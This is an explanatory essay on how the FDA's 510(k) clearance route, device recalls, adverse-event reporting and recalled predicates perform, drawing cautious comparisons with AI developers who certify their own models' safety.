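# What Medical Device Clearances and Recalls Show About Self-Certified AI Safety

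## How does a medical device reach the market by resembling an older one?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which range from tongue depressors to pacemakers and include software that reads medical scans. Most devices the agency reviews before sale reach patients through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker compares its new device with a predicate, an earlier device that is already legal to sell. If the FDA agrees that the two are "substantially equivalent", the new device can go on sale, usually without a clinical trial.

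Congress created this route in 1976, and decades of records document defects and recalls among the devices that came through it. Those records are relevant to artificial intelligence because many AI developers judge the safety of their own products. In self-certification, the developer declares that its product meets the requirements, and no outsider checks before release. A 510(k) clearance differs because a regulator reads the maker's evidence and can refuse clearance. The device records therefore cover products that went on sale with thin evidence that a regulator had reviewed, and any lesson for self-certified AI has to account for that review.

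### Device classes and routes to market

The FDA has sorted about 1,700 generic types of device into three classes by risk, according to its guide for makers, *Classify Your Medical Device*. Tongue depressors are in Class I, the lowest-risk class, tibia nails and powered wheelchairs are in Class II, and implantable pacemakers are in Class III (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021, *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*). Devices in all three classes must meet general controls, such as registration, record-keeping and good manufacturing practice. For Class II, the FDA can add special controls, such as performance standards or patient registries. Class III is for devices that support life or could pose an unreasonable risk, and that regulators know too little about to write adequate special controls.

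A device's class largely determines its route to market. Most devices need no review before sale. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), which the FDA commissioned from the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, put the exempt share at 67% of devices entering the market. About a third came through 510(k), and 1% through premarket approval (PMA), the strictest route. Makers of exempt devices generally still have to follow manufacturing-quality rules, according to the FDA's *Class I and Class II Device Exemptions*, but they send the agency no evidence before they sell.

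A new kind of device with no predicate can reach the market through De Novo classification if its risk is low or moderate. The maker has to show that general controls, alone or with special controls, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Once the FDA grants the request, the device can serve as a predicate for others, according to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*.

PMA is for Class III devices. The maker has to prove in a clinical trial that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective, whereas a 510(k) maker often relies on laboratory bench tests and description. Very few devices take the PMA route. Dubin and colleagues counted 310 original approvals from 2008 to 2017, compared with 28,246 510(k) clearances. The trials are often weak. Earlier research they cite found that only 27% of the studies behind approved cardiovascular devices were randomised and 14%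 were blinded in any way. Makers can also alter an approved device through supplements to the original approval, often with little or no clinical data.

### A 510(k) submission, step by step

The maker starts by finding a predicate. According to the FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices*, almost any device that was ever legally on the US market will do, including one from before 1976 or one no longer sold. The statute rules out devices that the FDA took off the market or that a court found adulterated or misbranded. In practice, makers mostly pick recent devices. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covers 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. They had an average of 2.6 predicates each. The newest predicate was 3.6 years old on average, and the oldest was 7.4.

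The reviewer then compares the new device with the older one in a fixed order. The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), guidance for reviewers and industry, gives the example of a knee implant with a new coating. Other coated knee implants are already on sale, and the maker names one of them as the predicate. Both devices have the same intended use, so the submission passes the first test. The coatings differ chemically, so the reviewer must decide whether this difference in technology raises a different question of safety or effectiveness. It does not, because the questions for either implant are whether the body tolerates the coating and whether the coating affects how the implant stays fixed. The maker must then show, with data, that the new implant is as safe and effective as the predicate. The maker may use test methods from a hip implant that already has the new coating, but the hip implant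 cannot be the predicate.

The guidance also gives examples of new devices that fail the equivalence test. A laser for dissecting embryos is not equivalent to a mechanical tool because its maker has to address the effect of heat on the embryo, which was not a concern with the mechanical tool. A new version of a surgical device for external injuries may fail on intended use if it is meant for a body cavity, where the risk of infection is different. Makers also cannot establish equivalence by taking the intended use from one device and the technology from another with a different use, which the FDA calls a "split predicate".

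Refusals on these grounds are uncommon. New devices often differ from their predicates in technology but can still count as "substantially equivalent", because the agency rarely finds that the difference raises a different question. A new intended use accounts for only about 10% of refusals.

The maker does the testing and writes it up. The file contains specifications, draft labels, a side-by-side comparison with the predicate and, where needed, results from bench tests, animal studies or clinical studies. For some devices a simple table of characteristics is enough. The average submission is about 35 pages long, according to the FDA's *Content of a 510(k)*, and most cleared devices need no clinical data. The maker also certifies that everything in the file is true and that it omits no material fact. Reviewers can ask for more, but since 1997 the law has required them to consider the "least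 burdensome" way of showing equivalence when a device's technology differs from the predicate's, and to request only the minimum information that would support a decision.

The FDA's *510(k) Submission Process* sets out the timetable for the review that follows. Once the agency has checked that the file is complete, a lead reviewer reads it and should contact the maker within 60 days of receipt. The two sides resolve small gaps by telephone or email. For larger ones, the reviewer sends a formal request for additional information, which puts the review on hold, and the maker has 180 days to answer in full. If it misses that deadline, the FDA treats the submission as withdrawn. The agency aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time on hold.

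The FDA clears a device by letter, and the maker can start selling it at once. The FDA does not usually inspect the factory first, though inspectors may come at any time afterwards. A maker that is refused can send a new 510(k) with more data, ask for De Novo classification, petition for a change of class, or apply for PMA. The FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* describes these steps and the rule for later changes. When a maker modifies a cleared device, it decides whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and so needs a new submission. This rule matters for the comparison with AI because the maker's first judgement is a small element of self-certification within a reviewed system.

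### The 1976 law and the untested predicates

Before 1976, the FDA generally did not review devices before sale. When Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments that year, many devices were already in use. The law let them stay on the market and required the FDA to classify them. Advisory panels considered the risks of each type of device and recommended a class. Neither the panels nor the FDA assessed the clinical safety or effectiveness of individual devices, as the Institute of Medicine committee later stressed.

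A new device that resembled one of the old ones could then enter the market on the same terms. This was partly for fairness between competitors. In its 1986 memorandum *Premarket Notification Review Program*, the FDA worried that new makers of old types of device would otherwise lack "marketing equity" with established makers. It also worried that a loose reading of equivalence would let devices with new risks onto the market without adequate control.

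Congress meant 510(k) to be a temporary measure while the FDA classified devices, according to the Institute of Medicine, but it became permanent. A 1990 law let makers cite devices that came to market after 1976, including ones that had entered through 510(k). A device cleared today can therefore be compared with one cleared a few years ago, which was compared with an earlier one, and so on back to a product that was simply on sale in 1976. Even some high-risk types remained eligible for 510(k) for decades, including all 25 types of pre-1976 Class III device that the FDA still had to deal with in 2011.

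The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine whether the process protected patients and promoted innovation. On patient protection, the committee concluded that 510(k), with some exceptions, "is not intended to evaluate the safety and effectiveness of medical devices", and that it could not be made to do so while the standard remained equivalence to any previously cleared device. A finding of equivalence means the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If nobody ever established how safe the predicate was, the finding gives little assurance that the new device is itself safe. The committee advised against spending more on fixing 510(k) and recommended that Congress replace it once the FDA had enough information to design a successor.

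The committee did not think there was a public-health crisis, and it reasoned that long use of the older devices in clinics gave at least some confidence in them. This reassurance is weaker than it looks, because the committee also found the available data on devices after sale too poor to be a useful guide to their safety. Even if some devices were unsafe, bad records could partly explain why no crisis was visible.

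The FDA (2011) replied in a press release of 29 July. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device centre, said that devices had "a strong track record of safety and effectiveness" and that the process "should not be eliminated", though the agency was open to proposals for improving it. In guidance three years later, the agency argued that safety and effectiveness underlie every equivalence decision, because reviewers rely in part on an earlier determination that the predicate's safety and effectiveness were reasonably assured. The FDA did review safety and effectiveness for predicates that came through De Novo. But for a predicate that traces back to a pre-1976 device, the earlier determination concerned the level of control suitable for a type of device, and the committee was right that this does not test the device itself. The committee also found that most predicates were either pre-1976 devices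 or devices cleared through 510(k), so its objection applies to most of the system, which remains in force.

### What counts as a recall

The usual remedy for a defective device on the market is a recall. The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* defines a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that the agency considers to be in violation of the law. A correction leaves the device in place and can be a repair, a new label, a changed setting or closer monitoring of patients. Patients with a recalled implant often keep it, since surgery to remove it may be riskier than leaving it in.

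The FDA grades each recall by the danger of the product:

- Class I: a reasonable probability that use will cause serious harm or death.
- Class II: possible temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm.
- Class III: harm is unlikely.

Recall classes are numbered in the opposite order from device classes, so a Class I recall is the most serious kind even though a Class I device carries the least risk.

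The maker almost always starts the recall. According to the FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?*, the agency can order one if a firm refuses to act on a dangerous device, but it has rarely needed to. A firm that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must report it within 10 working days, and the FDA then assigns the recall's class and monitors the work. A recall therefore means that a device had a problem and that somebody, usually the company that sells it, noticed and acted.

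### Who checks before sale

Checks before sale vary in strictness. In the least strict, the maker alone decides whether its product is good enough. In the next, a third party assesses the product, usually for a fee from the maker. In a stricter check, a regulator reads evidence that the maker has produced, and in the strictest, a regulator demands clinical trials of the product itself. The comparison below places three kinds of device and two kinds of AI product on this scale.

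| Product | Step on the scale | Who checks before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt device | Maker alone | The maker, under general rules that the FDA can enforce later |
| High-risk AI system in the EU | Maker alone, for most types | The developer, under the EU AI Act's procedure of "internal control" |
| Frontier AI model | Mostly maker alone | The developer, with outside testing that rests largely on agreement |
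| 510(k) device | Regulator reads the maker's evidence | An FDA reviewer, who can ask for more data or refuse |
| PMA device | Regulator demands trials | The FDA, on evidence about the device itself |

A frontier model here is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. None of the five fits clearly at the third-party step, but some closely related cases do. Makers of certain devices can send their 510(k) to a private reviewer that the FDA recognises, and some high-risk AI systems in the EU must be assessed before sale by a notified body, an organisation that an EU state designates for this purpose.

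*Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies AI and society, made an earlier comparison between AI oversight and FDA regulation. The institute judged that oversight of the most capable models involved less outside scrutiny than the FDA's, and it recommended that regulators approve such models before release. But it used the FDA's treatment of Class III devices, the highest-risk class, as its standard. Few devices are treated this way, and a comparison with 510(k) holds AI developers to a much lower standard.

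Even that lower bar is stricter than self-certification. A 510(k) maker has to persuade an outside reviewer, who can put the review on hold until the tests are done. The device cannot be sold without the reviewer's clearance letter. A self-certifying developer may run better tests than many device makers, but it does not have to convince anyone outside the company before release.

Failures among cleared devices are better evidence about self-certified AI than successes are, because cleared devices go through a review that self-certified AI does not. If unsafe devices have got past a reviewer, removing the reviewer is no reason to expect fewer of them, other things being equal. This doesn't show how many failures to expect, so a recall rate for hip implants or glucose meters is not a forecast for a language model. Some failures may also come from the predicate system itself, and those would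 be relevant only to a developer that defends a new model by its similarity to an old one. Good results for cleared devices are weak evidence for self-certification, because they may be due to the review, or to makers holding back weak submissions they expected the FDA to refuse. Exempt devices are the closest to self-certified AI in who does the checking, but the FDA exempted most of them because so little can go wrong with them.

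## How often are cleared devices recalled, and what does a recall measure?

Makers have recalled about one in nine of the devices that the FDA cleared from 2008 to 2023. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)*, checked all 48,376 devices against the FDA's recall records and found at least one recall for 5,355 of them, or 11.1%, with a median follow-up of 9.6 years. The rate varies by type of device. Within plastic surgery, it was 4.1% for lasers and similar energy devices and 14.6% for implants and fixation devices, though the implant and fixation group had only 41 devices.

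Recalls tend to come in the first few years after clearance. Maisel's *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data*, written for the Institute of Medicine's review, followed devices cleared from 2003 to 2009. Makers had recalled 1.6% of them within one year of clearance, 7.4% within five and 8.5% within six. The yearly rate was highest in the first three years.

### Why a share of recalls is not a rate

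*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) gives a much larger figure, 71%, for the share of serious recalls that involved devices cleared through 510(k). It covers the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA judged could cause serious health problems or death. Eighty of the devices (71%) had come through 510(k), 21 (19%) through PMA, and 8 (7%) were exempt from review. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen concluded that the regulatory process needed reform. An FDA spokeswoman replied that the 80 recalls "should be kept in perspective", according to the National Center for Health Research's *Report Blames Speedy FDA Clearance for Medical Device Recalls*. Firms started 3,510 device recalls of all kinds in those five years, according to *Medical Devices*, a 2011 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for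 Congress.

The 71% is a share of recalls. It doesn't show how likely a cleared device is to be recalled, because nearly all the devices that the FDA reviews come through 510(k). Earlier GAO figures, quoted in the systematic review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, allow a rough correction. From 2003 to 2007, the FDA cleared about 12,100 devices through 510(k) and approved about 170 original PMA applications. PMA devices were about 1.4% of the total but accounted for 19% of the serious recalls. Counting every approved change to a PMA device as a separate device raises the PMA share only to about 6%. These years only partly overlap with the period of the recalls, and some of the recalled devices were probably older, but the gap is wide enough that PMA devices almost certainly had a disproportionate share of serious recalls.

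Zuckerman and colleagues had stronger evidence for a narrower finding, that 13 of the 80 recalled 510(k) devices were in Class III and should normally have gone through PMA.

Other researchers have also mistaken a share for a rate. *An Analysis of Foot and Ankle Device Recalls* concluded that PMA devices are less likely to be recalled. Its evidence, as MedTech Dive reported, was that 158 of 161 recalled devices had come through 510(k) and only one through PMA. But 99.6% of the orthopaedic devices that reached the market from 2008 to 2017 came through 510(k), so one would expect a figure close to 158 if the two routes were equally safe.

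### The cohort study and its surprise

Dubin and colleagues took every device cleared or approved from 2008 to 2017 and looked for recalls up to the end of 2019, which gave each device between 2 and 12 years on the market. They measured the time to each device's first recall, so that a few products with many recalls could not distort the result.

| | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
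| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a Class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of any recall within 9 years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a Class I recall within 9 years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

The study summarised the difference as a hazard ratio, which compares how fast first recalls occur in two groups. The hazard for PMA devices was 2.74 times that for 510(k) devices (95% confidence interval 2.19 to 3.44). For Class I recalls, it was 7.30 times as high (4.39 to 12.13). The study tested the hypothesis that 510(k) devices were the riskier group and rejected it. Yet 97% of the recalled devices in the data had come through 510(k), because there were so many more of them.

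Earlier studies had suggested the opposite. Day and colleagues reported in 2016 that 510(k) devices were 11.5 times as likely as PMA devices to be recalled. *Assessment of Cardiovascular and Noncardiovascular Medical Device Recalls* (Somberg, McEwen and Molnar, 2014) covered only serious recalls from 2005 to 2012, and found them for 0.92% of 510(k) clearances and 0.45% of PMA approvals. In that study's data, the two routes had the same rate until 2009, and then the 510(k) rate rose.

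Much of the disagreement comes from how studies count PMA devices. Somberg and colleagues used 5,728 PMA approvals over eight years as their denominator, whereas Dubin and colleagues found 310 over ten. The larger number probably includes supplements to earlier approvals. Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, counted 373 original approvals from 2008 to 2019 and 10,776 supplements to them. Makers recalled 97 of the 373 devices, or 26%. Adding the supplements to the denominator lowers the rate to 0.9%.

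Counting only original approvals fits the FDA's database better, because the agency files a recall under the original approval even when a supplement introduced the fault. But this method is also biased, because a significant change to a 510(k) device requires a new clearance, which adds a device to the denominator, while a PMA supplement adds nothing. The PMA devices in the 2023 study had an average of 29 supplements each, and each extra supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. Some of the gap in recall rates between the two routes may arise because a single PMA number covers many versions of a product.

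In Dubin's cohort, the comparison between routes also changes direction from one specialty to another. In cardiology, makers recalled 33% of PMA devices and 13% of 510(k) devices. In orthopaedics, they recalled 11% of 510(k) devices and one of the 24 PMA devices, which is too few to conclude anything. According to Dubin and colleagues, Day's team studied the 20 companies with the most recalls and assigned each company to a single specialty, so every Medtronic device counted as orthopaedic, including its heart devices. Day's team probably counted supplements as well. An earlier abstract, *FDA Approval and Recall Trends for Orthopaedic Devices* (Rozenshteyn, Park and colleagues, 2015), reported that PMA approvals had grown by 88 a year for two decades, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 31 original approvals a year.

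PMA devices are riskier to begin with, so their higher recall rate does not mean that clinical trials make devices less safe. One would expect a higher rate even if the trials prevented many failures. To measure the effect of the trials, researchers would need similar devices that had gone through different routes, and these studies do not have them. The same problem would arise with AI if regulators required outside assessment only for the most dangerous systems. Those systems could fail more often than self-certified ones even if the assessment worked.

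PMA devices may also get more attention after approval. In research on high-risk devices reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, 40.0% of devices with a required post-approval study had serious recalls, compared with 22.6% of the others. The FDA may have ordered studies for the devices it was most worried about, or the studies may have revealed problems that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. These explanations have very different implications for safety, and recall data alone cannot show which is correct.

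### What a recall records

GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) covers 3,934 recalls from fiscal years 2020 to 2024, of which about 9% were Class I, 88% were Class II and 3% were Class III. They include recalls for minor problems, such as breathing equipment labeled with its date of manufacture instead of its expiry date, and for severe ones, such as heart pump catheters that pierced the wall of the heart, causing serious injuries and deaths.

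Recalls also vary widely in scale. Dhawan and colleagues list a 2025 recall of two units of a laser whose console label lacked a required danger symbol. A 2019 recall of Allergan tissue expanders, whose textured surface was linked to a form of cancer, covered more than 4 million units. Each counts as one recalled device in a study like Dubin's.

The ranking of device fields can therefore change with the grade of recall counted. In Dubin's cohort, makers recalled 16% of 510(k) radiology devices and 10% of 510(k) anaesthesia devices. But only 0.2% of the radiology devices had a Class I recall, compared with 3.4% of the anaesthesia devices, which include ventilators. Class I recalls are the better guide to serious harm, but they are so rare that small groups of devices may have none.

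Not every recall reflects badly on the decision to clear a device. Maisel found that errors in the manufacturing process caused 29% of 510(k) recalls, and materials or components caused another 16%. A reviewer reading test results has little chance of catching a fault that arises later in a factory. Design problems caused 28%, and badly controlled changes caused 12%. These two categories are the most relevant to AI, since software has little manufacturing in the usual sense. Design problems also seem to be more dangerous. Among the PMA devices in their 2023 study, Dubin and colleagues attributed 29% of all recalls to device design, but just over half of Class I recalls.

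Some harmful products are never recalled. Bayer withdrew Essure, a permanent birth-control implant, without a formal recall. The FDA repeatedly warned about laparoscopic morcellators, surgical tools linked to the spread of potentially cancerous cells inside the abdomen, but no recall followed. A recall's class can also mislead. Dubin and colleagues judged that the Class II recall of a DePuy metal hip implant mattered far more for public health than the Class I recall of a surgical stapler cleared in the same year.

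### Defects that nobody detects

Recalls also depend on someone noticing a problem. All 3,934 recalls in GAO's data were voluntary. The maker identified the problem in 96% of them, and the FDA identified it in nearly all the rest. The FDA gained the power to order recalls in 1990 and has used it four times, but not since 1992.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 devices, and 10% of the devices in each group are defective. Hospitals and makers watch the first group closely and detect 80% of the defective devices, which leads to 80 recalls, a rate of 8%. In the second group they detect only 40%, which leads to 40 recalls, a rate of 4%. The second group's recall rate is half as high because people watched it less, not because its devices are safer. In general, the recall rate is the defect rate multiplied by the chance of detection. If 15% of the second group were defective, its recall rate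 would be 6%, still below the first group's 8%.

This arithmetic also limits how much detection can explain, because nobody can detect more than 100% of defects. If dangerous defects were equally common in PMA and 510(k) devices, the sevenfold difference in Class I recalls would mean that at most about 14% of the dangerous defects in 510(k) devices were detected. That seems low for defects that can kill people, so PMA devices probably have more of them. Detection could more easily explain the smaller difference in all recalls. Differences in recall rates for AI-enabled devices and for devices with recalled predicates may also reflect detection, unless the groups compared get similar scrutiny.

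GAO describes a case in which the maker's own monitoring failed. In 2023 an FDA investigator inspected a company that makes blankets for warming patients with hypothermia. Some of the blankets had overheated and burned people, but the company had not reported the burns, as the law requires, and lacked proper procedures for reporting them. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the company began a recall that December. Without the inspection, the blankets might still have had no recall on record.

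### What MAUDE contains

Reports of the burns should have gone into the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database, the FDA's main collection of adverse event reports, which describe deaths, injuries and malfunctions that may involve a device. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals have to report certain events, while individual clinicians and patients can choose to. FDA officials told GAO that they receive and review 2 to 4 million reports a year. According to RAPS, more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE come from manufacturers, so the companies that supplied the evidence for clearance also supply most of the evidence about what happened afterwards.

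MAUDE is of limited use for measuring safety. A report doesn't establish that the device caused the harm, and the database doesn't include the number of devices in use, which is needed to calculate a rate. Descriptions are often incomplete, and many events go unreported. Maisel found that only 30% of death reports about 510(k) devices concerned devices with a recall. The other 70% may include many deaths from the patient's illness while the device was working properly, as well as deaths involving defects that never led to a recall, but MAUDE doesn't show how many there were of each.

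Voluntary reports do little to fill the gaps. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals. On average, 45% said they had encountered an adverse event involving a device, but only 17% had ever reported one. These averages are rough because results varied widely between surveys, and the two figures come from partly different sets of studies.

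Reports about software are especially scarce. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that 215 of 5.1 million reports from 2015 to 2019 were filed under product codes for software that is itself a device, a count that excludes software inside other devices. *Postmarket Safety Surveillance of FDA-Cleared Prescription Digital Therapeutics* found two reports up to April 2025 about programs that doctors prescribe as treatment. Low counts in MAUDE are weak evidence that software is safe. Such software may seldom hurt anyone, but harm could also go unreported, because a wrong output leaves no broken part behind and a doctor may never connect it with a missed diagnosis months later.

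Better device identifiers would help researchers find the missing denominator, which is the number of patients who used a device. The FDA has a database of unique device codes, but when Dubin and colleagues wrote in 2021, those codes were not yet linked to patients' electronic health records. Without that link, hospitals cannot easily find everyone who received a recalled model, and researchers cannot easily count the patients who used it without trouble. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether a hundred reported injuries came from a thousand patients or a million.

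### Late reports and the Philips recall

Manufacturers have 30 days to report an event after they learn of it, or five working days if urgent action is needed to protect public health. For a 2025 study in *The BMJ*, Alexander Everhart and colleagues compared the date on which a manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date on which the FDA received the report, using 4.43 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. According to BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, 71% arrived on time, 4.5% took 31 to 180 days, and 9.1% took longer. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. About 600,000 reports were demonstrably late. The release's opening figure of over 1.2 million late reports also includes those with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time.

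Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, and many of the devices were infusion pumps and glucose monitors. About 7% of death reports were late, compared with 14% of malfunction reports. But these categories are unreliable because manufacturers often file deaths as injuries or malfunctions, as MedTech Dive noted in its coverage of the study. Reports about riskier devices were late more often, even though those devices may get more formal study after approval. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those about Class III devices, the highest-risk class, were late, compared with 6.9% of those about Class I devices, the lowest-risk class.

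BD, whose infusion pumps were among the devices with the most late reports, disputed the impression that it had held back customer complaints. A spokesman told MedTech Dive that the reports came from a review of 2 million service records dating back to 2018, which the company carried out after an inspection in March 2020. If so, BD already had evidence of these events in its files but had not recognised it as reportable, which can happen without any intent to hide problems.

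The Philips recall shows how serious such delays can be. In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators because the foam that muffled their noise was breaking down. Journalists at ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* found that the company had received thousands of complaints before the recall and had not passed them on to the FDA. Customers reported respiratory illnesses, kidney and liver conditions, and cancer. According to GAO, the FDA has received over 500 reports of deaths associated with the machines since 2021. These reports don't prove that the foam caused any particular death or illness. But a researcher who counted recalls in 2020 would have missed the foam problem, although the company already had complaints about it.

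The case led two senators to request GAO's 2025 audit, which found weaknesses in what happens after a recall begins. FDA officials said they often lacked the staff to read makers' progress reports or to check in person whether hospitals had received and followed recall notices. The agency reviews a maker's plan for a voluntary recall but cannot require changes. One maker proposed only to revise a device's instructions, and agreed to remove the device after emails and several teleconferences. 62% of the recalls GAO examined were still under way. A recall date therefore marks the start of a correction, and patients may keep using the device for some time.

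A federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped the FDA from filling three recall staff positions, and the health department planned further cuts to the agency. The FDA identifies only about 4% of the problems that lead to recalls, so the direct effect on the number of recalls may be small. But its inspections uncovered the blanket burns and led BD to search its own records. If recalls fall in the next few years, fewer inspections could be one reason and safer devices another.

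## Do defects pass from an older device to those cleared on its strength?

Makers can still use almost any recalled device as a predicate for a new 510(k) clearance, because the law excludes only devices that the FDA or a court has ruled out, and nearly all recalls are voluntary. In January 2023, the medical journal *JAMA* published two studies of what happens later to devices cleared this way.

### Two studies of recalled predicates

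*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices that had come through 510(k) and had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Forty-four of them (28%) had already had an earlier Class I recall. The researchers identified predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for a total of 265 later devices. For 50 of those 104, at least one of the later devices had a Class I recall.

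These shares mean little without a comparison group, since recalled predicates might be just as common among devices that were never recalled. Kadakia and colleagues therefore matched predicates that had a Class I recall with predicates that had none, and compared their descendants. Descendants of the recalled predicates were 6.40 times as likely to have a Class I recall as descendants of the others (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

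Class I recalls are rare, so this ratio can still mean a small risk. Dhawan and colleagues counted 11 Class I recalls among 3,194 plastic surgery devices, or 0.3%. Multiplying that rate by 6.4 suggests that about 2% of descendants would have a Class I recall. This estimate is rough because makers recall plastic surgery devices less often than other 510(k) devices.

Only about one in four of the recalled predicates had been recalled before the FDA cleared the newer device, according to ScienceBlog's *Loophole enables FDA approval of unsafe medical devices*. The rest were recalled afterward, so the study's conclusion that many recalled devices use predicates with "a known history of Class I recalls" is too strong for most of these cases. A ban on citing recalled predicates would have caught only about a quarter of them. To catch the rest, someone would have had to recheck the newer devices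 after their predicates were recalled. *Expert: Studies Linking Recalled 510(k) Devices to Problematic Predicate Products* (Schmitt, 2023) reports that Eric Henry, an adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, recommended that manufacturers do this.

Alexander Everhart, who later led the research on late adverse event reports, also led the team behind the other *JAMA* study, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*. It used a much larger sample, the 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018, and defined a recalled predicate differently, counting only Class I or Class II recalls that were still under way. Of the new devices, 93.9% cited predicates with no ongoing recalls, 4.3% with one, 1.0% with two and 0.8% with three or more. By the end of 2020, makers had recalled 4,007 of the new devices, or 11.4%.

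Everhart and colleagues found that devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.31 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 2.84 to 15.77) to have a Class I or Class II recall themselves than devices whose predicates had none. That difference equals 81.2% of the average recall probability in the whole sample.

Later accounts disagree about the baseline for the 81%. The University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* uses devices that had no recalled predicates, while MedTech Dive uses the average device. The 81% is actually the gap in recall risk between devices with and without recalled predicates, expressed as a percentage of the average risk. The difference matters little here, because devices without recalled predicates make up 94% of the sample and their recall rate must be close to the average.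 With either baseline, the risk goes from about 11% to a little over 20%. Schmitt made a more misleading error, reporting that 6.1% of the 4,007 recalled devices had cited a recalled predicate, when the study's abstract gives 6.1% as the share among all 35,176 devices.

The highest-risk group had only about 280 devices. An extra 9.31 percentage points of recall risk for each comes to about 26 more recalls. Even if the predicates caused all 26, that would be less than 1% of the 4,007 recalls.

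Two other features of a submission were associated with recalls. The probability of a recall was 1.25 percentage points higher with an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) in the number of predicates, and 0.78 points lower with the same increase in the age of the newest predicate. Everhart's team suggested that newer predicates may have problems not yet discovered, and that combining several devices can affect safety in unexpected ways.

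The FDA responded to the studies by pointing to the small number of serious recalls. *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk* (Herper, 2023) quotes the agency's figure of "less than 150 over 5 years", which the agency compared with the more than 120,000 devices that had gone through 510(k). The recall figure covers five years, but at about 3,000 clearances a year, 120,000 devices would take some 40 years to clear, and many of the older ones are no longer on sale. The rarity of Class I recalls also has no bearing on whether recalled predicates help to predict them.

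### Inherited flaws, risky products and closer scrutiny

The most direct explanation for these results is that the new device copies the flaw. A maker seeking 510(k) clearance has good reason to stay close to the predicate's design, because every difference may require more data. In research reported by Healio (2024), design was the most common reason for Class I recalls of cardiovascular devices. A design flaw can spread to any device that copies the design, whereas an assembly error usually stays in one factory. This makes inheritance more plausible for Class I recalls than for recalls in general, and may be one reason Kadakia's ratio is so much larger than Everhart's. Testing in patients would rarely have exposed a copied flaw before sale, since only 6.2% of the recalled 510(k) devices in the cardiovascular research had undergone any.

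But some types of product are riskier than others, and a new device usually cites a predicate of the same type. *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles, 2024) covers 31,904 devices that the FDA cleared from submissions made between 2008 and 2020. Many of these devices must also be in Everhart's sample. Makers recalled 24% of the devices that sustain or support life, compared with 10% of all devices. The rate was 16% in radiology and 2% in physical medicine.

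Differences like these can produce a misleading association even if no flaw passes from one device to another. Suppose 1,000 infusion pumps each have a 5% chance of a Class I recall, and 9,000 simple instruments each have a 0.5% chance. Makers recall 50 pumps and 45 instruments. Each of the 10,000 products then serves as the predicate for one new product of the same type and risk.

| Predicate | Descendants | Expected Class I recalls among them | Rate |
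|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 95 (50 pumps, 45 instruments) | 2.7 | 2.9% |
| Not recalled | 9,905 (950 pumps, 8,955 instruments) | 92.3 | 0.9% |

Descendants of recalled predicates have three times the recall rate of other devices only because more of them are pumps. Comparing pumps with pumps and instruments with instruments would remove the difference. Kadakia's study used matching for this purpose, and its 6.40 figure is only as reliable as the resemblance between the matched predicates. Everhart's team used regression to relate recalls to the number, age, similarity and recall status of a device's predicates, which helps separate these features from one another. None of these features measures how dangerous the type of product is.

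Zhalechian and colleagues tested this more directly. The regression in their *Electronic Companion to "Harmonizing Safety and Speed"* controls for:

- the type of product, using the FDA's product codes
- the device's class, and whether it is an implant or sustains life
- the country of the maker
- the age of the predicates and their similarity to the new device

The researchers also scored each submission on how recent its predicates' recalls were. A recall on the day of submission counted fully, one from five years earlier counted half, and one from ten or more years earlier didn't count. With all the controls in place, recent predicate recalls still predicted a recall of the new device, as did the number of Class II recalls among its predicates. Product type therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole association. But the regression may understate how much product type explains, because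 the researchers merged rare product codes into broad groups. One group of miscellaneous orthopaedic products contained 11% of all the devices.

In the same regression, the number of Class I recalls among a device's predicates made no clear difference to its risk of recall (p = 0.33). This does not necessarily contradict Kadakia's result, because Zhalechian and colleagues were predicting recalls of any class, and their recency score already accounted for Class I recalls. They also had few cases, since the average device's predicates had far less than one Class I recall between them.

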